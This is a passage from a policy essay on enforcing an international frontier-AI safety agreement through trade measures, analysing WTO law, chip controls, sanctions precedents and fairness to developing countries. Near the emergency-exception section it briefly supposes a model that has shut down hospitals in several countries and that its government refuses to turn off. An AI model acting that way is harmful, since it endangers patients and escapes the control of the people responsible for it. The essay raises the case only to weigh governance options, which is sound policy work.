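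The most dangerous possibility is a war over Taiwan. alesziegler argues that chip controls weaken China's incentive to avoid military aggression. A war would probably stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. China would lose less from that if it already couldn't buy those chips, and it might even gain if its rivals lost their supply. China has many other reasons to avoid such a war, so this effect may be small, but misjudging it could do far more harm than losing an order for planes.

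### Making a threat easier to accept

A coalition could reduce some of these risks by starting with small measures. It might first limit new cloud contracts for frontier training, then chip sales, and turn to other trade only if those failed. This would give the target time to negotiate and would limit the damage from a mistaken accusation. But it would also give the target time to stockpile chips, so gradual measures suit a country that refuses a safety audit better than one that is close to a dangerous capability.

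Automatic triggers address a different weakness, that members may lose their nerve when they have to act. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback" procedure that let any participating country restore UN sanctions after 30 days, and Russia and China could not veto it. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Iran did not give way. In November it ended an agreement on renewed inspections, so the IAEA had even less access than before. An AI coalition that depended on inspectors could lose them in the same way.

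The target country also needs to know exactly how to get the measures lifted. American chip controls have been a poor model. The rules on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in four months, and no Chinese safety policy would have affected them. Chatham House complains that such reversals leave even allies unable to plan. A better rule would name the test, the body that judges it, and the date by which chip sales must resume if the country passes. Congress could write that date into law so a later president could not withhold the chips to get some other concession.

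China would have more reason to accept if the threat came with a deal that bound both countries. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that such a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Congress could, for example, pass limits on American developers that took effect on the day China adopted equivalent ones. China would then know what the United States was offering, and American companies would not have to slow down first. The United States currently has no binding national limits on frontier development, so it would be threatening China for refusing a standard that American companies don't have to meet.

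Even then, chips would be a risky reward. If China could buy as many as it liked after agreeing to slow down, it could build up the computing power to break the agreement later. Letting Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies, as in Rhodium Group's looser scenario, would be safer because the cloud companies could watch for forbidden training runs and stop them. The Chinese government might object that Washington could end this access at any time. China would probably ask for something harder to take back, such as a permanent tariff cut, or for the right to send its own inspectors into American data centers.

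## Would world trade law allow it?

Suppose Canada has joined an AI safety agreement and South Korea has not. Canada bans three South Korean products: a chatbot subscription, a car with an AI voice assistant, and a car seat designed with the help of AI. Both countries belong to the WTO, so South Korea could ask a panel, usually three trade experts, to rule on the ban. The ban breaks several basic WTO rules, so Canada would need an exception to defend it.

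### The rules the ban would break

The text of GATT survives as the WTO's agreement on goods. Article I requires each member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats any country's. Canada would break this rule by admitting German cars with voice assistants while refusing similar Korean ones. Article XI forbids bans and quotas on both imports and exports, so refusing to sell chips to uncertified countries would need an exception. Canada would break Article III if it applied stricter rules to foreign AI products than to Canadian ones.

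*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on trade sanctions over AI, suggests a way around the equal-treatment rules, which protect only "like" products. Customers may not regard an AI product that threatens rights or security as like one that doesn't. This argument might work for a chatbot, but it is weaker for a car seat, because few buyers know which AI model helped to design it. The argument would not help with Article XI, which forbids the ban whether or not the products are alike.

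The chatbot subscription falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS also requires equal treatment of members, but a country has to open its market only in the services it has listed. Many countries listed computer services in the 1990s, and lawyers could argue over whether those categories include chatbots. A country may have promised more than it realized, as the United States did when it opened its market in "recreational services". The WTO's judges decided that this included gambling and treated the US ban on foreign gambling websites as a quota of zero, so the United States lost the case to Antigua.

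### Is the ban necessary to protect life?

GATT and GATS both allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health. In a legal appendix to their certification plan, Trager and colleagues list four questions that a WTO panel would consider: how important the interest is, how much the measure helps to protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether the country could reasonably use something less restrictive.

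Canada could easily show that preventing an AI catastrophe is important, but it would have more trouble showing that the ban would help prevent one. In 2001 the WTO upheld a French ban on asbestos, whose fibers cause cancer in people who breathe them, but a Korean car seat designed with AI is no more dangerous to a Canadian driver than any other seat. Canada would therefore have to argue that the ban would push South Korea to regulate its AI developers, which is more plausible if many large markets impose the same ban than if Canada acts alone.

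South Korea could reply that Canada should test the AI products it imports instead of banning them. Canada's best answer is that testing a voice assistant does nothing about a more dangerous model that the developer keeps at home. This is a reasonable defense of a ban on AI services, but a weaker defense of a ban on the seat, because tracing every AI-designed part would burden thousands of manufacturers and add little pressure. A uniform tariff like Nordhaus's would be even harder to defend, since it would also tax goods that have nothing to do with AI.

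An exception for public morals might suit Canada better. The 2021 chapter argues that it could cover sanctions over AI, citing a 2014 case about an EU ban on seal products. In that case, the WTO accepted that Europeans' moral objections to the way hunters killed seals could justify a ban. Canada could similarly argue that Canadians think it wrong to pay for recklessly developed AI. The ban would then serve its purpose even if South Korea never changed its policy. Canada would need evidence that its public holds this view, and it still could not discriminate unfairly. The EU lost part of the seal case because its exemption for Inuit hunters favored those in Greenland over those in Canada.

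### Why the American turtle law failed, then passed

The closest precedent for judging imports by the exporting country's laws is a dispute over shrimp. Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, a kind of trapdoor that lets the turtles escape. The United States required its own trawlers to use the device, and a 1989 law banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

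In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panel rulings, found that the US law fell within an exception for conserving natural resources. But all of GATT's general exceptions also require a country not to apply its measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", and the Appellate Body found that the United States had not met this requirement.

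American officials certified countries only if they adopted essentially the same rules as the United States, whatever the local conditions. They also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when fishermen had used the device, although refusing that shrimp did nothing to protect turtles. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four Asian countries before imposing the ban. According to the WTO's guide to its work, it also gave countries in the Western Hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, financial help and more time to comply.

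The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Under new guidelines, a country could qualify with a program "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even if it didn't use the device. Officials had to explain why a country appeared to fall short and suggest remedies. The United States also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and Southeast Asia.

Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States was still imposing its own policy on others. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, holding that a country can make access to its market depend on the exporting country's policies, provided its rules are flexible enough to accept different ways of reaching the same result. The United States had to keep trying in good faith to reach an agreement with Malaysia, but it did not have to conclude one.

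An AI coalition could follow much of this example. It could invite every country to negotiate, accept foreign laws that differ from its own but work equally well, and give reasons for refusing a certificate. The US data center bill would do much worse, because it would require other countries to have laws that Congress itself has not passed, whereas American trawlers were already using the turtle device.

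Certifying countries instead of companies would be harder to defend. Trager and colleagues' plan would exclude a careful South Korean developer because its government's rules were lax, much as the United States had excluded shrimp caught without harming turtles. Canada could argue that the two cases differ, because another developer in South Korea might still build something that endangered Canadians. If a panel disagreed, Canada would have to admit products from developers that proved they were careful, and the South Korean government would face much less pressure to tighten its rules.

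The turtle rulings are also a weaker precedent than they look because they relied on the conservation exception, which requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation. A measure to protect human life has to be "necessary", which is a stricter test.

### Rules about how a product was made

A ban based on how a product was made, rather than on the product itself, will usually break the basic rules of world trade law, but an exception can excuse it. Trager and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the exceptions "arguably" extend to production methods. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, but GATT's members never adopted either ruling, and the later turtle cases took a more permissive approach.

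Production methods also matter under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers mandatory rules about goods, including rules on how they are made if the method is related to the product's characteristics. A safety rule for the car's voice assistant would probably qualify. A rule about the assistant's training might too, because training determines how it behaves. But the agreement probably would not cover a requirement that South Korea license its data centers, or a ban on seats designed with AI. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, reports that governments already notify the WTO's TBT Committee of AI rules, although how far the agreement covers AI remains unsettled.

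The TBT Agreement would help a coalition because it generally presumes that safety rules based on international standards do not restrict trade unnecessarily. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could set such standards, but its membership would have to be open to any WTO member. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-safe labeling standard as international because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. Standards set by a closed club of a few major AI powers could be rejected for the same reason.

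### The security exceptions

GATT, GATS and TRIPS each let a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Unlike the exceptions for health and morals, these security exceptions do not forbid unfair discrimination. But the action has to concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". A coalition that wanted to suspend a country's patents or copyrights would depend heavily on the security exception, because TRIPS has no general exception for measures that protect life.

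No panel had ruled on whether governments could decide for themselves when the security exception applied until 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. Russia argued that a panel had no power to review its security measures. The panel disagreed, ruling that a government can largely decide what its security interests are, as long as it acts in good faith, but that a panel decides whether there is an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a country. Russia won because the panel found that an emergency between Russia and Ukraine had existed since 2014.

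A case about pirated football broadcasts showed that even a real emergency doesn't justify every measure a country takes. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate service called beoutQ began showing the Qatari broadcaster beIN's football coverage. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that the emergency justified measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because Saudi Arabia was cutting off contact with Qataris. But the emergency did not justify refusing to prosecute the pirates, because the refusal had almost nothing to do with that aim. A coalition that let its companies copy Korean films would likewise have to explain how the copying helped protect people from dangerous AI.

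The United States lost several security cases in December 2022. It had put tariffs on steel and aluminum in 2018, arguing that a worldwide glut of metal threatened industries its military needed. The panels found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States cited China's crackdown on Hong Kong's freedoms, but the panel held that the situation was not grave enough. The 2021 chapter predicted that the tensions over Hong Kong would qualify for the exception, which has turned out to be narrower.

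### Would the danger of an AI catastrophe count as an emergency?

World trade law would probably not allow such measures until something had gone badly wrong. The security exception covers measures taken "in time of" an emergency, not in anticipation of one. The emergency also has to concern relations between countries, and South Korea could be on good terms with Canada even while a South Korean developer was close to losing control of a model. If the two governments disagreed about joining a treaty, a panel would probably treat that as an ordinary political dispute.

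Canada would have a much stronger case if a Korean model had shut down hospitals in several countries and the South Korean government had refused to turn it off. But a safety agreement is meant to prevent such an incident, so an exception that applied only afterwards would come too late.

Canada could use the exception for military supplies to withhold chips from a country whose armed forces would use them, but not to withhold car seats. The exceptions also protect measures that carry out a country's duties under the UN Charter, so a coalition would be much safer legally if it had a binding Security Council resolution, though the United States and China could each veto one.

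Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that restrictions on AI trade are "prima facie" compatible with trade law. This is too optimistic about their import ban, because at first sight the ban breaks the rules and the countries imposing it would have to prove that an exception applied. They think the ban would probably pass the necessity test if it was effective at reducing the risks, but the target country would dispute its effectiveness. They also cite the emergency clause without discussing the rulings that limit it, and they do not address the case of careful companies in uncertified countries.

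An import condition that covered only AI services and models inside products would be the easiest to enforce. It would also have a better chance before a WTO panel than a broader one, especially if it exempted countries that met the standard without joining the agreement.

### What would losing a case cost?

The WTO's system for enforcing its rulings has not worked properly since December 2019, when American vetoes on new judges left the Appellate Body with too few members to hear appeals. A losing country can now appeal to a body with no judges, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this with the 2022 steel rulings.

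On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, saying that the Appellate Body had created obligations WTO members never accepted.

Around 60 WTO members, including Canada, China, the EU and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The European Economic and Social Committee says the arrangement covers about 60 percent of world trade. China could therefore get a final ruling against a European or Canadian AI ban, but the United States has not joined, so it could block a ruling against its own ban. This means a coalition of the countries that take WTO rules most seriously would face the greater legal risk.

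Even a ruling that never takes effect can help a country bargain. China won a WTO panel report in July 2026 about Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese vehicles, and the two countries have repeatedly postponed its adoption while they look for a settlement. A ruling against an AI ban would also help the targeted country justify retaliation. Since 2021, EU law has let the EU retaliate without the WTO's permission if the other side blocks a ruling by appealing.

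Brazil's new complaint against the United States may test whether WTO rules allow a trade penalty based on labor standards. Brazil is challenging two tariffs, one of 25 percent and another of 12.5 percent that followed an American investigation into forced labor. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel in November, but under WTO rules it cannot block a second request alone.

Reform is unlikely to restore the old system soon. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) reports that in September, members discussing dispute settlement agreed they needed to relearn the system's history. On November 30, the WTO's director-general said substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the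 WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is in 2028.

The United States has proposed that when a country invokes the security exception, a WTO panel should record this but not review it, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A coalition could then defend almost any AI ban as a security measure, and China could defend cutting off rare earths in the same way.

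A waiver would be the safest legal route. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, under which countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants so that rebel groups can't sell diamonds to pay for wars. Under WTO rules, three-quarters of the members can grant a waiver, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a country that expected to be the target of an AI-related trade ban could prevent consensus by objecting.

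The Montreal Protocol's trade bans had no waiver, but no country ever challenged them at GATT or the WTO. The bans exempted non-parties that met the treaty's limits, which would have helped in court. Also, once the largest trading countries had joined, few countries were left that might bring a case. An AI coalition without the United States or China would exclude a country that has the legal expertise to bring a case and the means to retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

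## Would excluded countries accept it as fair?

Most of the world could consider a trade ban unfair even if it survived a WTO case. Political theorists discuss this as a question of legitimacy, a word with two senses. In the first sense, a rule is legitimate if it deserves support, for example because it serves a good purpose and its makers had the right to impose it. In the second, it is legitimate if the people who live under it actually support it. People in Lagos, for example, could hate a safety rule even if it protected everyone.

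Actual support matters for enforcement because governments can pass laws without applying them, as some have done with TRIPS and the FATF's standards. A government that resents an AI rule could get certified and then give its new regulator too little staff and money to enforce it. Inspectors also depend on local help, and an engineer who thinks the rule is foreign bullying is less likely to report a hidden training run. Resentment can also spread to the coalition's own voters, as drug companies learned in the fight over AIDS medicines.

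### Rules that others wrote

At the UN in September 2026, 128 delegations raised the subject of AI, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). However, Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, cites a 2024 UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

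The best reply is that an AI catastrophe would harm excluded countries too. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If a model built in California or Hangzhou helped someone release an engineered virus, the virus would reach Barbados regardless of what Barbados had signed. A treaty that restrained frontier developers would protect Barbadians and place little burden on them. Waiting for every government to agree on the text would leave them exposed for longer.

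This is a good argument for having the rule, but a weaker one for letting a few countries write it. Bengio also listed concentration of power among the major threats, and a small group that decided who could have advanced AI would concentrate power further. Pakistan's foreign minister said he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The argument also doesn't persuade governments that doubt the danger. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". A coalition led by the United States would struggle to change his mind, since President Trump has called concern about AI risks a "hoax".

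How much the rule would restrict a poorer country depends on the threshold. Stauffacher would limit binding rules to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and show capabilities well beyond earlier models. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which few developers outside the richest countries and China could pay. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, costs about $1.4 million, which a well-funded startup in Nairobi could afford.

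The threshold would probably also fall. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a limit meant to hold capabilities constant would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in just over four years. So a government that signs because the rule doesn't restrict it today has good reason to want a vote on later changes.

### Who bears the cost

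Malawi has no frontier developers, so paying for a regulator good enough to earn a certificate under Trager and colleagues' plan would add almost no safety there and would use money that could have gone to nurses.

Supporters can answer that developers might move to whichever country had no rules. This is a serious concern in Malaysia, which has large data centers, but much less of one in Malawi. Stauffacher suggests handling such differences the way governments handled banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on stricter shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. Under a similar approach to AI, Malawi might need only a short law against unlicensed large clusters of chips.

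The import ban could hurt Malawi more than the cost of the regulator. If Malawi joined the agreement and China did not, Malawi would have to refuse products that contain Chinese AI, including free models that its clinics and schools might be using. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that people across the developing world find Chinese open models appealing and often more affordable than American ones. Unlike an American company, which could pay to switch, a Malawian clinic might have to do without.

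### Protection disguised as safety

Exporters have long suspected that rich countries use safety standards to keep out competitors. In 2001 three World Bank economists estimated that strict European limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, would cost African exporters of nuts, grain and dried fruit $670 million a year compared with the international standard. The stricter limits would make Europeans only slightly safer, preventing fewer than two deaths a year per billion people. Later research on peanuts found no significant effect on African exports, so the real cost may have been much smaller.

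An AI standard could have the same fault. A compulsory $5 million test would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a Kenyan startup. But if the test applied only to frontier models, it would fall mainly on the large companies that a protectionist government would want to help. Stauffacher argues that obligations should depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. A coalition could make this principle more convincing by applying the standard to its own developers first.

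### The carbon border levy

The EU's carbon border levy shows how countries react when a large market charges them for falling short of its standards. It covers imports of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. European factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the levy makes importers pay a similar price for emissions abroad, minus any carbon price paid there. If making a ton of Indian steel released 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide and the European price was €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, the full charge on that ton of steel would be €200. If India had charged €10 per ton of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe €175. The levy applies to goods imported since January 2026, and the charge will rise in steps until 2034 as European factories lose their free emission permits.

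India has called the EU's carbon border levy unilateral and unfair. It points out that rich countries caused most past emissions and promised in the UN climate treaties to do more than poor ones. India still emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per person as the EU. Brazil, China and South Africa have also objected, and Russia complained to the WTO in 2025. The levy doesn't exempt least-developed countries such as Mozambique, which sold most of its aluminum to Europe when the EU adopted the levy. The EU answers that without the levy, factories would move to countries with no carbon price.

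Countries have adapted despite their complaints. India is building its own carbon market and Türkiye passed a law to create one in 2025, partly, it seems, to keep their companies' carbon payments at home. In a trade deal concluded in January 2026, India failed to get an exemption, but the EU promised it any flexibility given to other countries. The EU also said it planned to provide €500 million to help India cut emissions.

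An AI import ban would be harder to defend than the levy in two ways. An Indian steel mill can lower its own charge by cutting emissions, but if whole countries are certified, a careful AI developer in an uncertified country can't avoid the ban by its own efforts. The EU had also charged its own factories for carbon since 2005, long before it charged foreign ones, while the United States has no comparable record on frontier AI. The ban would be easier to defend in one respect. India can say that Europe caused most of the climate problem and is asking others to pay for it, whereas rules aimed at frontier AI would put most of the burden on the United States and China, which create most of the danger.

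### People who had no say

Trade penalties also hurt people who did not choose their government's policy. If Bangladesh stayed out of the agreement and the coalition put a tariff on all its exports, as in Nordhaus's climate club, garment workers could lose their jobs over a technology their country does not build. Many people cannot vote their government out, so the penalties cannot be justified by holding voters responsible for its policy.

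A better answer compares the harm from the penalty with the harm it might prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's frontier AI program adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. That is an average of 800,000 deaths. A penalty with a 10 percent chance of ending the program would save 80,000 lives on average, which could justify a lot of economic hardship.

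Bangladesh has no frontier AI program, so penalizing it would prevent almost no risk and would have almost no justification. Yet trade pressure would work most easily on countries like Bangladesh. The case for harsh penalties is strongest against the United States and China, which are best able to resist them. A coalition that applied pressure wherever it worked would mostly punish countries that posed little danger.

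Narrow measures are easier to defend. Refusing to rent out large clusters of AI chips, for example, would do little harm to garment workers.

### What China and developing countries want

China's government presents itself as the defender of excluded countries. Asked about the American shipment-verification project in Panama, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "exclusive groupings", according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

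China has some evidence for this charge. In August 2026, Reuters reviewed a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race* (2026), the letter warned that countries joining China's framework would probably be excluded from the American coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. China replied that each country has the right to choose its partners.

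China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which grew from 29 members to 38 by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). It operates outside the UN system, and its founders include Brazil, Ethiopia and Indonesia (Caixin Global, 2026). In October China invited more countries to join and said each had a right to "foundational capabilities for independent AI development" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*).

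China's position is partly self-serving, since it has used its control of rare earths to pressure other countries. Its Shanghai organization is also easy to accept because it seems to demand little. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the founding treaty, describes cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, but mentions no penalties and no limits on frontier models. Even so, a safety coalition that told Brazil or Indonesia to leave the organization might lose them.

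Developing countries mostly ask for computing power, skills and a voice. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw agreement on four points: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in infrastructure and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Limits on frontier models were not among them. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs stressed that countries need the capacity to use and govern AI, "not access alone".

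The UN dialogue has the broad membership that a small coalition would lack, but it does not have American support. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that not all countries backed the dialogue when it began in September 2025. That month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

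Developing countries also disagree among themselves. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president opposed regulating AI before it causes harm. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their minerals, which they want to process at home rather than export raw. A coalition could therefore win over some of these governments by offering investment or training, without changing its safety standard, but others would object to the standard itself.

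### What fairer terms would cost

If countries object that others wrote the rules, the most obvious remedy is to give them a seat on the governing body. Stauffacher adds that rich countries should pay for developing countries to take part, since a seat is of little use to a government that can't afford to send an expert. But more members take longer to agree. The Montreal Protocol has a useful compromise. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries agree. Under a similar rule for AI, neither group could lower a computation threshold alone, and no single country could block the change. Voting would still be too slow for an emergency, so a smaller expert body would need the power to suspend chip sales for a few weeks while the members met.

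Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for protectionism. The UN learned the value of fair procedures from its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, who at first could not see the evidence against them or appeal to anyone independent. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures against one of them, a Saudi businessman named Yassin Kadi, for violating his right to defend himself. The Security Council then created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and dozens of people have since come off the list. Fairer procedures helped protect the sanctions from being struck down in court, but they take time. A country racing to finish a dangerous model could file an appeal to delay the penalty. To prevent that, the coalition could keep chip sales suspended during an appeal and require a decision within, say, 60 days.

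Advance notice has a similar drawback. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) proposes that trade partners warn one another before restricting chip exports, except in urgent national security cases. This would help an Indian company plan its data center, but it would also give a determined outsider time to stockpile chips.

Kushe and Mugdha would also have trade partners tell each other about AI safety incidents that may cross borders. This would give countries without frontier developers some of the information they need to protect themselves. Some trade agreements hinder such openness by limiting when governments can demand a company's source code. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, warns that a ban on such demands would threaten efforts to hold AI companies accountable. But more openness would require developers to trust more governments with their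 secrets.

Developing countries got ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol, but a ten-year delay for frontier AI would make the rule almost useless. Even a two-year delay would give developers time to move a training run to a country with a later deadline. The coalition could avoid most of this problem by delaying only the duties that need new staff, such as licensing, while banning unlicensed large training runs from the first day.

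Exempting small members from the import bans should also do little to weaken the bans. In 2025 the EU exempted companies from its carbon levy on imports if they bring in less than 50 tons a year of most covered goods. About 90 percent of importers became exempt, but the levy still covers about 99 percent of the emissions. Similarly, letting Malawi keep using Chinese models would take almost no pressure off China. The coalition would have to watch for companies elsewhere that bought Chinese AI services through a Malawian subsidiary.

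Giving 120 countries $5 million each a year for regulators and training would cost $600 million a year, several times what the Montreal Protocol's fund spent annually in the 1990s. Frontier developers could pay part of this through license fees, but donors might be slow to deliver. Stauffacher notes that many people in the Global South think nuclear powers never fully kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He wants help with AI to be "real, funded, and early".

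A coalition could also treat countries that meet the standard without joining as if they were members, as the Montreal Protocol does. This might suit a government that was willing to regulate its developers but not to join an American-led body. But such a country would not have to apply the trade bans. In the earlier ten-country example, the last outsider gains 2.5 by joining if the other nine are all members. If three of the nine meet the standard without joining and keep trading with the outsider, the gain falls to 1. If five do so, it disappears. The coalition could therefore accept only a limited number of compliant non-members.

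Guaranteed access to AI's benefits may matter most to poorer countries. Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder". He suggests paying to adapt open models to local languages and needs, sharing regional computing centers, and funding open models that any country can use. The coalition would lose some leverage, because it could not withhold these benefits from a country that stayed out. It would give up the least leverage by guaranteeing low-risk uses, such as weather forecasts and medical tools, and keeping control of the computing power needed for frontier training.

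China is already making offers of this kind. In July 2026 Xi promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If 130 countries shared those places equally, each would get about eight a year. The coalition could afford to offer much more.
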